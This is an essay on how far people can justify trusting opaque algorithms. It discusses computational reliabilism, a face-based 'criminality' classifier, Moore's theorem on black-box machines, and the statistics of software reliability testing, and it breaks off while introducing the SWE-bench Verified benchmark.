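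The case is weaker evidence than it looks. Recommendations can match those of local doctors and still be wrong, and doctors in two countries may disagree because they have different drugs or customs. The American success is also doubtful, since Durán himself cites reports that IBM had exaggerated it, including one by the news site Stat about "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. Still, a hospital in Seoul cannot assume that an accuracy figure from New York applies there.

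The third type, which Durán calls the *social construction of reliability*, covers debate, replication and the other ways communities come to accept or reject a program's results. After the proposal about baricitinib, doctors led by Ennio Favalli warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as the one that causes shingles. The researchers who had made the proposal agreed not to recommend the drug for patients with weakened immune systems, but the program's answer still stood for other patients, and work on the drug continued.

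Durán says that technical performance and scientific grounding are each necessary for justification, but that neither is sufficient. He seems to relax this for the twin program, whose answer people could come to believe after trials. He admits that he assigns no weights to the indicators and gives no rule for cases in which they conflict. The lack of a rule matters when a doctor and a program disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that comparing their reliability at different levels of generality can give different results. The program may be more reliable than the doctor on chest X-rays in general but less reliable on images from a portable machine.

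### Wu and Zhang's classifier of faces

Durán's main example is a program that performed well on its tests but that he thinks nobody should believe. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs, some 1,120 of people without criminal convictions and 730 of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" using features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. Wu and Zhang reported an AUC of 0.954 and announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

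Durán takes the figure to mean that the network classified about 95 per cent of the faces correctly. This is a mistake. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a program ranks cases:

AUC = the probability that a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one

Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Labelling the faces also requires a cut-off score, and accuracy depends on where it is set. If Wu and Zhang had set the cut-off above every score, the network would have labelled everyone non-criminal and been correct for 1,120 of the 1,850 people, or 61 per cent, but its AUC would still have been 0.954. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width and the cut-off lies halfway between them, an AUC of 0.954 corresponds to an accuracy of about 88 per cent.

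Wu and Zhang also checked whether the network had merely memorised its examples. They retrained it with labels assigned at random, with equal probability, and its accuracy was about 48 per cent, roughly what guessing would give. (This figure is an accuracy, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.954.) The original result therefore seems to have depended on some real connection between the photographs and the labels.

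But the test could not show what the connection was. Suppose the people in one group had mostly gone to a different kind of photographer. Random labels would break the link between label and photographer just as they would a link between label and face, so accuracy would fall to chance in both cases. Wu and Zhang tried to allow for lighting, angle and clothing, but they may not have thought of every difference.

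Durán denies that the result justified believing that anyone in the photographs was a criminal, however accurate the network was. He says researchers can inflate accuracy by selecting data and adjusting a network's settings, and adds that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted well although it was wrong about how the planets move. His main reason is that the network had only faces and labels, and nothing about the laws that determine who counts as a criminal or the social, economic and psychological causes that researchers use to explain crime. In his view, it had indicators of technical performance but none of scientific practice.

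The comparison with Ptolemy supports a weaker conclusion. An astronomer using Ptolemy's tables had poor grounds for believing Ptolemy's account of the heavens, but fair grounds for believing that Mars would appear roughly where the tables put it. Likewise, an accurate network would give no support to a law about faces but might still support a belief about one person. Also, by Durán's own definition, an algorithm is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. If the network met that standard, it is hard to see why the lack of a theory of crime should matter, unless the view also requires grounding in theory and so is no longer only about reliability.

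One better defence of his verdict is that the network was probably not reliable outside the collection, in which about two people in five had the label "criminal". Suppose that 1 person in 100 in a city has a conviction, and that the network is right about 88 per cent of people both with and without convictions. Among 10,000 residents, it would flag 88 of the 100 with convictions and 1,188 of the 9,900 without. Only about 7 per cent of those flagged would have a conviction. The network would do even worse if it had learned a photographer's habits. Knowing something about crime and about where the photographs came from helps people judge whether a result will hold for new cases.

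Another defence is based on what would have happened if the output had been false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes theories on which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. A belief formed from an X-ray can meet this condition, because without pneumonia the patient's lungs would have looked different. But if a convicted man had never committed his crime, he would presumably have had the same face, and the network would have given him the same score. These are theories of knowledge rather than justification, but they help explain why even an accurate score seems a poor reason to call a particular man a criminal.

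Durán also applies the argument against transparency to the AUC, claiming that it is circular to justify an output by the functions that produced it. This is unconvincing, because an AUC only compares scores with labels and contains no information about the network's internal workings. He concedes in a footnote that tools for explaining a network could show that it had ignored scientifically relevant features.

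### Alvarado's three objections

Ramón Alvarado, who argued alongside Symons against trusting simulations by default, thinks Durán cannot so easily set aside the machine's internal workings. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado 2024) raises three problems, concerning the transmission of warrant, features internal to an artefact, and opacity about errors.

Warrant is whatever entitles a person to a belief, and the problem of transmission is how warrant passes from the indicators to the output. Durán says that indicators confer reliability but deliberately leaves open how. The vendor of the X-ray program may employ excellent engineers and follow every standard, and still sell a bad program because the training images were unsuitable. Good engineers make a good program more likely, so their involvement is some evidence, but how much depends on how often programs developed this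 way turn out well. Durán offers individual cases rather than success rates.

The problem about internal features is that a device's reliability depends on them. Durán's own comparison with a microscope raises this problem for him. He says that people trust microscopes partly because their makers use the laws of optics, but that is a fact about the lenses inside the tube. BenevolentAI's map of genes and drugs is likewise part of the program. "External" evidence can therefore include knowledge of a system's design, as long as the user doesn't have to trace how the system reached a particular output. The view is still defensible in this form, but it gives less reason to trust the X-ray network, because no engineer wrote a theory of pneumonia into its weights.

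If a validation study finds 40 errors in 1,000 images, the radiologist knows roughly how often to expect an error, but not what kind. The system might next miss a faint pneumonia that anyone could miss, or it might make a bizarre mistake. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, agree with Alvarado that people need some basic information about how a system works to get an idea of its possible errors. They want developers to provide a "construction model", which is far less detailed than a record of every calculation. It lists the main design choices and components, the problems the developers foresee, and what they have done about them.

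### Rare but egregious errors

Humphreys thought reliabilism was the wrong theory for neural networks. He argued in a 2020 talk that a high success rate has to be weighed against the severity of the errors, since a bad enough error can undermine the belief that an agent knows what it is talking about. He called these cases statistically insignificant but serious errors. They are too few to change the success rate noticeably, but so egregious that he thought people should stop treating the program as a source of knowledge.

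*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the argument with a program that forensic experts use to match faces to suspects. The program has an excellent record but then identifies the wrong person. If it had been right 9,990 times out of 10,000, this error would lower its success rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

An error can be egregious because it does great harm, as when a court convicts an innocent person. Harm is a good reason to demand more accuracy, but it is not evidence that the program is less accurate than people thought. An error can also be egregious because no competent person would make it. If the X-ray program gave a picture of an empty table a score of 0.92, radiologists would have reason to doubt its other scores, because it could not be responding only to disease in a lung. Even if nobody uses the program on empty tables,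 its past successes might have depended on the same irrelevant feature that produced this score, which would make them weaker evidence than they seemed. Humphreys' argument is most persuasive about errors of this second kind.

Durán accepts that the problem is real but denies that one such error must always end trust. He first asks whether the error happened by chance, such as through a passing fault in a calculation. To find out, the user should rerun the program under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the fault is systematic. If it doesn't recur, she may keep her trust. This is a reasonable way to treat glitches, but a network with fixed weights will normally repeat its mistakes, so nearly all the errors that worry a radiologist will be systematic.

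When errors are systematic, Durán looks for an indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. An inadequate indicator supports reliability only under certain conditions. For example, a face-recognition program may work well until people start wearing masks during a pandemic. Durán advises users to suspend their trust until the old conditions return or the developers adapt the program. The advice is sound, but users must notice the change to follow it, and a new scanner is harder to notice than masks.

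The loss of an Ariane 5 rocket seems to be a case of this kind, although Durán classes it under incorrect indicators. The guidance software had to convert a number for horizontal velocity into a format with a maximum of 32,767. The number was too large, and about 37 seconds after launch the rocket went off course, began to break up and destroyed itself. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked. Durán treats the failure as a statistically insignificant error by a system with a good record, but that record came from flights and tests that did not cover the new rocket's speed, at which the error was to be expected.

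An incorrect indicator is one that should never have been treated as a sign of reliability, as when someone trusts the classifier of criminals because it measures faces precisely. Under Durán's proposed "anti-defeat clause", a user may keep an indicator unless a better one is available to her that would undermine her belief, in which case she must adopt the better one. Oddly, someone who has never heard of criminology has no better indicator available, so her ignorance keeps her belief justified. The clause would be more plausible if it also covered indicators that the user ought to have known about.

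In the example of a missing indicator, NarxCare, a program that rates patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn as a drug user and "shopper" because prescriptions for her pets appeared under her name. Nobody judging the program's reliability had allowed for this. Durán responds by giving scientific and social debate priority over the other indicators in critical cases, so that the relevant community can override an earlier judgement. Doctors who checked Kathryn's history, for example, could have found the mistake. But then their check, rather than the program's reliability, would justify the final belief. Durán grants that this is a partial return to human-centred epistemology.

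He is right that users need not discard a program after one terrible error. BenevolentAI's proposal remained useful for many patients after researchers learned that it was dangerous for some. Users can often keep the program and trust it in fewer cases. But to do this they have to work out which other cases resemble the one that went wrong, which is hard when nobody knows what the program responds to.

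### The program and its reader

The discussion so far has treated reliability as a property of the program. Schmidt and Blatt think this leaves out half of the process, in which a person with certain training and assumptions reads the result on a screen and forms a belief. If a rescue robot's screen reads "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows the robot's limitations will be more cautious. The same display can therefore contribute to a reliable process in one person and an unreliable one in another.

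The difference can be large. Suppose again that an X-ray program raises an alert for 90 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 10 per cent of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it will raise 90 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so a doctor who believes every alert will be right half the time. Another doctor believes an alert only if the patient also has a fever and a cough. Suppose 80 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 20 per cent of the rest have both symptoms, independently of the program's errors. She will accept 72 correct alerts and 18 false ones, so 80 per cent of the alerts she believes will be correct, but she will also disregard 18 correct alerts.

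*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends Durán's scheme to such teams by treating complementarity as another reliability indicator. Complementarity means that a person and a system do better together than either does alone. If it is a reliability indicator, a hospital cannot tell how reliable its diagnoses will be from the vendor's figure for the program by itself. It also needs to know how its own doctors use the alerts. Therac-25's reliability likewise depended on its users as well as the machine, since its operators could not interpret the warnings they received.

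Schmidt and Blatt add that the required level of reliability should rise with the stakes. They borrow a well-known example in which a driver sees long queues at her bank on a Friday and goes home, remembering that it opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would cost her only a small fine, people tend to say she knows the bank will be open. If a late deposit would be disastrous, they tend to want her to check the hours first, although her memory is equally good in both cases. Some philosophers reply that she knows just as much either way and only has more reason to check when the stakes are high. Schmidt and Blatt hold that a harmful error, such as a false identification, gives users a reason to raise the standard even when it barely changes the system's record. They do not say how high the standard should be.

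### Whether the user has to know

Read literally, Durán's second definition requires only that the program be reliable, and doesn't mention what the user knows about the indicators. The American philosopher Laurence BonJour attacked this kind of theory in 1980 with an imaginary clairvoyant called Norman. Norman's power is completely reliable under certain conditions, but he has no evidence for or against it. One day it leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Many philosophers think this belief is not justified, because as far as Norman can tell it is only a hunch. A radiologist would be in much the same position if she used a reliable program with no manual, no test results and no experience of using it.

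The opposite case is just as awkward for the literal reading. Two hospitals each buy a program whose manual reports 95 per cent accuracy. One vendor got the figure from an honest study. The other invented it, and its program is poor. The radiologists who use the two programs have the same evidence and reason equally well, but on this reading only the first is justified. It seems fair to say that the second has a bad source, but not that she has been careless.

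Schmidt and Blatt argue that computational reliabilism is a hybrid. They note that Durán and Formanek appeal to the "JJ principle" (roughly, that someone who is justified in a belief must also be justified in believing that they are justified) and expect people to give reasons for regarding a process as reliable. Goldman's theory doesn't require such reasons. Schmidt and Blatt think the requirement makes sense for a theory meant to guide action, because users can judge which programs are reliable only from their own evidence.

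The hybrid reading is better for anyone deciding whether to rely on a program. A hospital cannot follow the rule "believe the programs that are in fact reliable", because it cannot tell directly which programs those are. It has to go by signs, and it should be able to say what they are. But not everyone who benefits needs to have the evidence themselves, provided that somebody has gathered it and reported it honestly. If the radiologist learns that the vendor invented its figures, she loses her justification for relying on the program, even if it works well. A new comparison on the hospital's own patients could restore her justification.

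## What inputs and outputs alone can reveal

When a hospital compares a program's scores with known diagnoses, it produces what Ashby called a protocol, a list of inputs and outputs. Anything the hospital concludes about future patients is inferred from that list. The limits of such inferences are easiest to see in boxes much simpler than the X-ray program.

### Counting the rules that still fit

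Suppose a box has five switches, each either on or off, and one lamp. The switches have 2⁵ = 32 possible settings. A rule for the box states whether the lamp lights at each setting, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. If an engineer tries ten different settings, 22 remain untested, and 2²² = 4,194,304 rules fit her results. After she has tried 31 settings, two rules remain, which differ only in whether the lamp lights at the last setting.

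At every untried setting, half of the 4,194,304 surviving rules also light the lamp and half don't. If the engineer began by treating all the rules as equally likely, and the lamp then lit at 31 settings in a row, she should still give it only an even chance of lighting at the last one.

She needs far fewer tests if she knows something about how the box works. Suppose the lamp depends only on how many switches are on, and not on which ones. That number can be anything from zero to five, so only 2⁶ = 64 rules are possible, and six tests, one for each number, settle all 32 settings. If she also knows that turning on more switches never turns the lamp off, three well-chosen tests are enough. She would have to try every setting to prove either assumption from tests alone, though fewer tests might disprove it.

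Even with all 32 results, the engineer could not work out what is in the box. Suppose the lamp lights whenever at least three switches are on. A circuit that counts the switches that are on could produce this behaviour, and so could a memory chip that stores the 32 answers. She could not tell these boxes apart by working the switches and watching the lamp. She might distinguish them by timing the lamp or feeling the case for warmth, but then she would be recording more outputs.

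In *Behaving Well* (2003), Ranulph Glanville, a British cybernetician who wrote about black boxes for decades, says that there may never be a demonstrable connection between a system's organisation and the behaviour people observe in it. When observers say that the organisation causes the behaviour, he thinks, the cause belongs to their own account of what they saw. Someone who only wants to know when the lamp lights can ignore this problem, but a repairer can't, because a damaged memory cell might spoil one answer while a damaged adding circuit might spoil many.

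The number of possible images grows quickly with the number of dots. A picture made of 100 black or white dots can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, which is also the number of paths through Symons and Horner's program with 100 forks. An X-ray has far more dots and many shades of grey, so a year's worth of X-rays is a vanishingly small fraction of the images the X-ray program could receive.

### Machines with memory

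The engineer with the five switches needed to try each setting only once, because the same setting always gave the same result. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, called such a box a trivial machine. Glanville (2003), in *Machines of Wonder and Elephants that Float through Air*, quotes von Foerster's remark that such a machine "always bravely does the very same thing that it originally did". A non-trivial machine has internal states that change as it runs. A state is whatever inside the box at a given moment affects what it will do next.

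Two states are enough to mislead an observer. The box in this table has two buttons and a lamp that flashes green or red.

| | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| State A | Green, stays in A | Red, moves to B |
| State B | Red, stays in B | Green, moves to A |

The color a button produces can depend on the box's internal state, even when the box is working properly and nothing in it is random. Someone who finds the box in state A and presses the left button a hundred times sees a hundred green flashes, and may well conclude that the left button always gives green. If she then presses the right button once, she gets red, and when she presses the left button again, she gets red too.

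Ashby built a real box of this sort. The cybernetician Stuart Umpleby, in a recollection that the blog post *Anecdotes* (2013) reproduces, describes an aluminium case with two switches and two lights, in which pressing one of the switches changed the internal arrangement. According to Umpleby, Ashby spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to work out what it was doing, although he had made it himself. The story is second-hand, but the arithmetic makes it believable. In a box with two buttons, two colours and *n* states, there are 2*n* combinations of state and button. For each combination, a designer can choose any of *n* next states and either colour. That gives (2*n*)²ⁿ possible tables, which is 256 for two states, 46,656 for three and about 10²⁶ for ten. (Some of these tables describe the same behaviour under different names.)

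Anyone who has the table above and knows the current state can predict every flash. Glanville therefore goes too far in concluding that a non-trivial machine's behaviour is unpredictable because there are too many possibilities to examine. But an observer outside the box has neither the table nor the state, and cannot be sure how many rows the table has.

A neural network with fixed weights that scores one image at a time is a trivial machine in von Foerster's sense, however complicated it is. The software around it may not be a trivial machine. If that software adjusts the brightness of each X-ray to match the previous fifty, a patient's score will depend partly on who came in before her. A hospital that ran its test images once, in a single order, would probably not notice this dependence.

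### Moore's theorem

In 1956 the American mathematician Edward F. Moore worked out how much an experimenter can learn about a machine with internal states. The experimenter may press any sequence of buttons, choosing each press based on earlier results, and may even have several identical copies of the machine, all starting in the same state. Moore proved that for any finite experiment, some other machine would give exactly the same results but behave differently in a further experiment.

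The proof constructs the other machine. Suppose the longest run in the experiment had *k* presses. Take the original machine and add a counter for the presses. For the first *k* presses the new machine does whatever the original would do, and from the next press onwards it shows the wrong colour. No run in the experiment lasted that long, so every result is the same. The experimenter can rule out any one such rival with a long enough run, but a rival that changes later will still match every result, so he can never rule out all of them.

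Each rival needs more states than the original, up to *k* + 1 times as many. The experimenter could therefore exclude them if he knew that the box had only a few states. He would need a tight limit, because a counter needs little memory. Ten bits are enough to count past a thousand presses, and forty to count past a trillion.

Engineers sometimes build such a machine by accident. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous operation, because a software counter in its generator control units would overflow. Someone who ran those units for 200 days and monitored only the power output would have found nothing wrong.

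### When the number of states has a limit

A limit on the number of states changes the situation completely. Suppose a tester knows that the box with two buttons has at most two states, and that she can reset it to the state in which it started. She runs three short tests, with a reset before each:

- left, left gives green, green
- right, left, left gives red, red, red
- right, right, left gives red, green, green

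At the start, the left button gives green. After one press of the right button, the left button gives red, so the box must now be in a different state. Since it has only two states, she has found both. She can now use the left button to identify the state, because green means A and red means B. The last press in each test shows which state the previous press led to. She finds that the left button leaves the state unchanged and the right button switches it between A and B. After eight presses, she has the whole table and can predict the box's behaviour for as long as it keeps working.

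If the box might have three states, the same results prove much less. The first press of the left button could lead to a third state in which both buttons give green. That box would pass all three tests, and she would discover the difference only by pressing left and then right.

Engineers use this kind of reasoning in *conformance testing*, which checks whether a device follows a published design. For example, they might test whether a modem exchanges messages in the prescribed order. In the standard method, which M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow developed in the 1970s, testers bring the device into every state in the design, try every input there, and then use short sequences of inputs to check which state came next. If the device has no more states than the testers allowed for, passing all the tests proves that it follows the design. But for a device with two inputs, each state they allow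 for beyond those in the design roughly doubles the number of tests, so allowing for ten extra states takes about 1,000 times as many tests, and allowing for thirty takes about a billion times as many.

Sometimes no design exists, and the tester has to work one out, which is the aim of *automata learning*. In 1987 the American computer scientist Dana Angluin published an algorithm, L*, that tries out sequences of inputs and proposes a machine that fits the results. A teacher either confirms the proposal or supplies a sequence on which it fails, which the algorithm uses to improve its next proposal. The number of tests and proposals needed grows fairly slowly with the number of states, so the method doesn't have to go through all the possible tables.

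With a real sealed box, there is no teacher who knows the answer, so testers have to look for failures themselves. They can use conformance tests, which need a limit on the number of states, or random sequences, which may miss something. Even so, in 2015 the computer scientists Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll applied automata learning to programs that set up encrypted internet connections and, working only from outside, found new security flaws in three of them.

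For boxes whose inputs vary continuously, an assumption of regularity can help in the same way that a limit on states helps for machines with memory. Suppose a kitchen scale's error cannot change by more than 1 gram for every 100 grams of load, and a cook finds the scale exactly right at every multiple of 200 grams. Any load in between is within 100 grams of one she tested, so the scale can be wrong by at most 1 gram. We cannot simply assume something similar about the X-ray program, because researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to see can completely alter how a neural network classifies an image.

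### Where the missing premise comes from

Philosophers say that evidence *underdetermines* a theory when it also fits a rival theory. Sometimes no further evidence of the same kind would tell the two apart, as with the adding circuit and the memory chip, which light the lamp at exactly the same settings. A longer experiment would, however, rule out any one of Moore's rivals. These rivals are more worrying for a user, because they predict different outputs in cases she has yet to see and may have to act on.

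Moore's theorem is close to the older problem of induction. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no amount of past regularity logically guarantees that the regularity will continue, and Glanville applies the same thought to non-trivial machines. In 1955, a year before Moore's result, the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem a form that closely resembles Moore's counter. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions equally well, yet everybody expects the next emerald to be green. People are surely right to prefer the simpler description, but their preference doesn't come from the evidence.

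A tester who draws conclusions about untried inputs assumes something about the inside of the box, such as that it has few states or that similar inputs have similar effects. Random sampling can reduce what she has to assume, because it lets her estimate an error rate without restricting which rules the program might follow. But to apply that estimate next month, she still has to assume that the program will keep working as it did during the test.

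The evidence for these premises can be strong or weak. The tester with the two buttons might have seen the designer's drawings, or she might only have the manufacturer's word. *Optimizing for confidence* (Poss, 2018), a report on how people come to trust computing systems, uses the phrase "correctness by fiat" for when someone simply declares that a machine is correct. Its example is manufacturers who stated that their voting machines complied with the model that regulations required. Such a declaration takes almost no effort to make, but if it is false, the manufacturer or its customers may face the consequences later.

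Someone who opens the box still needs premises. Poss points out that a proof about a program concerns a specification or a model, and that no purely theoretical argument can fully establish what the physical machine will do. Somebody who reads the circuit diagram of the box with five switches has to assume that the builder followed it. Still, the reader of the diagram seems much better placed than the engineer, because she can check the wiring against it one connection at a time, whereas the engineer had four million rules left and no reason to prefer any of them.

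Testers usually also assume that nobody is trying to deceive them. Only a dishonest manufacturer would have a reason to put Moore's counter in a lamp. Cryptographic results show that some kinds of tampering with a program cannot be detected with any practical number of queries, which is one argument for letting auditors do more than submit inputs.

### Glanville's partly black boxes

In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, Glanville (1982) calls a box black when an observer does not know what is going on inside it, and white when the observer *believes* that he knows. By this definition, the box was white to the person pressing the left button for a hundred presses, and stopped being white when she tried the right one. Glanville at first described a box and its observer as gradually becoming white to each other, but he later treated both as non-trivial machines,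 which meant that neither could ever become fully white.

*All Boxes Are Black*, an essay that builds on his work, explains why an observer's success is only local. Her description of the box has worked so far in her own dealings with it, but it may fail tomorrow, and it may not convince somebody who knows more. She is also part of what she is studying, because each output affects what she does next, and her action is the box's next input. For example, a radiologist who stops sending portable X-rays to the program after a few odd scores will collect no more evidence about how it handles them.

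The essay concludes that people should talk less about opening black boxes and more about human decisions, such as what information goes into a machine and where an organisation uses the machine. Those decisions matter, and a hospital can examine many of them without understanding the network's weights. But some of them also affect what is inside the machine. The choice of training images helped determine what the X-ray network responds to, and the hospital cannot recover that choice from a list of scores.

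Glanville is right that a finite set of observations never makes an observer certain about an unrestricted box. But his view is less helpful for deciding which boxes to rely on, since he considers them all partly black. Logically, a kettle and the X-ray program could both do something new tomorrow. The radiologist, however, knows roughly what is inside a kettle and how few ways it can go wrong, and she has no comparable knowledge of the program.

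## Testing on sampled cases

Random sampling lets a tester estimate how often a black box gives a wrong output without knowing what rule it follows. If the X-ray program gives wrong scores to 4 per cent of the images a hospital takes, the share of wrong scores in a large random sample of those images will usually be close to 4 per cent.

Suppose the hospital picks 1,000 of last year's X-rays at random, runs the program on them, and finds 40 errors by comparing the scores with the patients' final diagnoses. A standard calculation puts the error rate between about 2.8 and 5.2 per cent. The range would be much the same whether the hospital takes 20,000 X-rays a year or 200,000, because it depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the fraction of images sampled. A test can therefore be informative even though 1,000 images are a tiny fraction of all possible ones.

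Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, calls this estimation and contrasts it with inference. Testers can estimate when they have samples of the cases on which people will use the program. Without such samples, they must infer from other evidence, such as results at another hospital. Shen argues that being able to run a program at will is necessary and sufficient for deciding whether to trust it, and that looking inside is not necessary. This is nearly right for estimation but less convincing for inference, because running the program on images from elsewhere does not show how similar those images are to the hospital's own.

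### When a test finds no errors

The arithmetic is simplest when a test finds no errors at all. Let p be the program's error rate. The program gets a randomly chosen image right with probability 1 − p, and gets n independently chosen images right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean result would be a remarkable stroke of luck. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which the luck required is 1 in 20:

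(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. To support the claim that the X-ray program errs on fewer than 1 image in 1,000, the hospital needs 2,995 images without an error. If it finds a single error, it needs about 4,740 images in total.

Doctors use the same rule in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who boasted of operations without deaths that n successes are compatible with a risk of up to 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a death rate of 3 per cent.

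People call the result a bound "at 95 per cent confidence". This means that a program with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would have at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 images without an error. It does not mean that this program has a 95 per cent probability of having a lower error rate, because that probability also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test.

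The bound is also not a good estimate of the error rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use the upper bound to be conservative may make worse decisions. Suppose a hospital knows from long use that its old program errs on 0.7 per cent of images, and a new program makes no errors on 300. The upper bound for the new program is 1 per cent. If the hospital treats that as the error rate, it will keep the old program, although the new one is probably better. If it had started by considering every error rate equally likely, it should now expect the new program to err on about 1 image in 302, or 0.33 per cent. The article advises using any real information available about the likely error rate, because different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting recommendations.

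### A billion hours without failure

The rule 3/p gives a practical number of tests for an error rate of 1 in 1,000, but some systems have to be far more reliable. For civil aircraft, engineers often quote a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. Supporting that at 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 × 10⁹ hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system which just met it would have about a one in ten chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

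Butler and Finelli (1993), two engineers at NASA, reached a similar conclusion about testing in the same year. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester who ran one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but they note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

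Testers usually fix each bug they find, and engineers had hoped to shorten testing by plotting how the failure rate falls and extending the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first bug was removed to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Even if the trend continued perfectly, testers would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, to find just the last bug they had to remove.

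Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and the ones that remain rarely cause failures and are hard to find. In one command and control system, the total running time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

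They also worked out what a clean record should mean to someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, then

probability of no failure for a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in a million of lasting another billion. Much greater confidence requires other evidence, such as the success of similar products or a mathematical proof about the design. Littlewood and Strigini examined these sources of evidence and found that each helps, but that even together they are not enough to meet the strictest requirements.

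Butler and Finelli thought this left two unappealing choices. People could relax the requirements to a level that tests can reach, or stop expecting experiments to show that critical software meets them. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to acknowledge the doubt openly. Their later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), restates the options as using such a system with limited confidence, not using it, or setting a weaker requirement, at least for its early years, and defending that choice as a political decision about acceptable risk. They found it discouraging that some requirements had become stricter without better ways to check them. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail no more than once in 10⁹ demands, compared with once in 10⁷ for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier.

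*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical class of software, while another part states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Relying on expensive analysis instead has a mixed record. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that the analyses behind claims that accidents are extremely improbable are often wrong.

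Some software can still be tested despite these results. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one case that matters, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini say the limit on what testing can show depends on how much testing is practical, and they object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Butler and Finelli's own figures support this, since their 1.14 million years of testing fall to 1.3 years if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second.

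The X-ray program can be tested quickly, since a computer can score images far faster than patients arrive. Three million images without an error would support an error rate below one in a million, and at ten images a second the computer would finish in three and a half days. But somebody also has to determine the right answer for each image, which for programs like this takes much longer than running the test. If three radiologists each spent a minute on every image, they would need 150,000 hours in total, or nearly 90 years of full-time work for one person.

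### Cases unlike the ones in the test

This arithmetic assumes that the test images are a random sample of the images on which the hospital will use the program. A difference between the two, called distribution shift, can change the error rate even if the program stays the same.

Suppose a vendor tests the program on 1,000 images, of which 950 come from fixed scanners and 50 from portable machines. The program makes 19 errors on the fixed-scanner images (2 per cent) and 7 on the portable ones (14 per cent), so the vendor truthfully reports an error rate of 2.6 per cent. In an intensive care unit where 60 per cent of the images come from portable machines, the same program would have an error rate of about 9.2 per cent.

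The unit can do this calculation itself if the vendor reports the two groups separately. The result will be rough, because 7 errors in 50 images are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 7 to 26 per cent. The method also works only for differences that somebody recorded. If the test contained no images from the hospital's new scanner, reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

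Shifts also occur after a fair test on the hospital's own patients. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* describes several ways this could happen to a diagnostic program. The hospital might replace the software that stores its records, so that the same facts reach the program in a different format. Richer people might move into the area, bringing a different mix of diseases. Or a celebrity might announce that she has a rare condition, leading many more people, most of them healthy, to ask to be tested for it.

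Bridge engineers can partly protect themselves by testing a part under more weight than it will ever carry. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no equivalent of weight. It fails on particular combinations of events, so testers do not know how to make a test harsher than real use in every relevant way. The hospital's best protection is probably to keep checking random samples of its current cases, which at least shortens the time it might rely on a result that no longer holds.

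### Wrong answers in the answer key

A tester counts an error when the program's output differs from the answer key, so a mistake in the key counts against a program that is right. Suppose the specialists who labelled the X-rays got 1 per cent of them wrong. A perfect program would then seem to make about 30 errors in 2,995 images. A program with no apparent errors would have repeated all the specialists' mistakes, perhaps because the same specialists had labelled its training images.

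The best documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024 to measure how well AI models write software. Each problem describes a real bug in a public program. The model writes a fix, and a script checks it with tests the model has not seen. Three engineers reviewed each problem before publication. AI developers came to report their scores on the set routinely.

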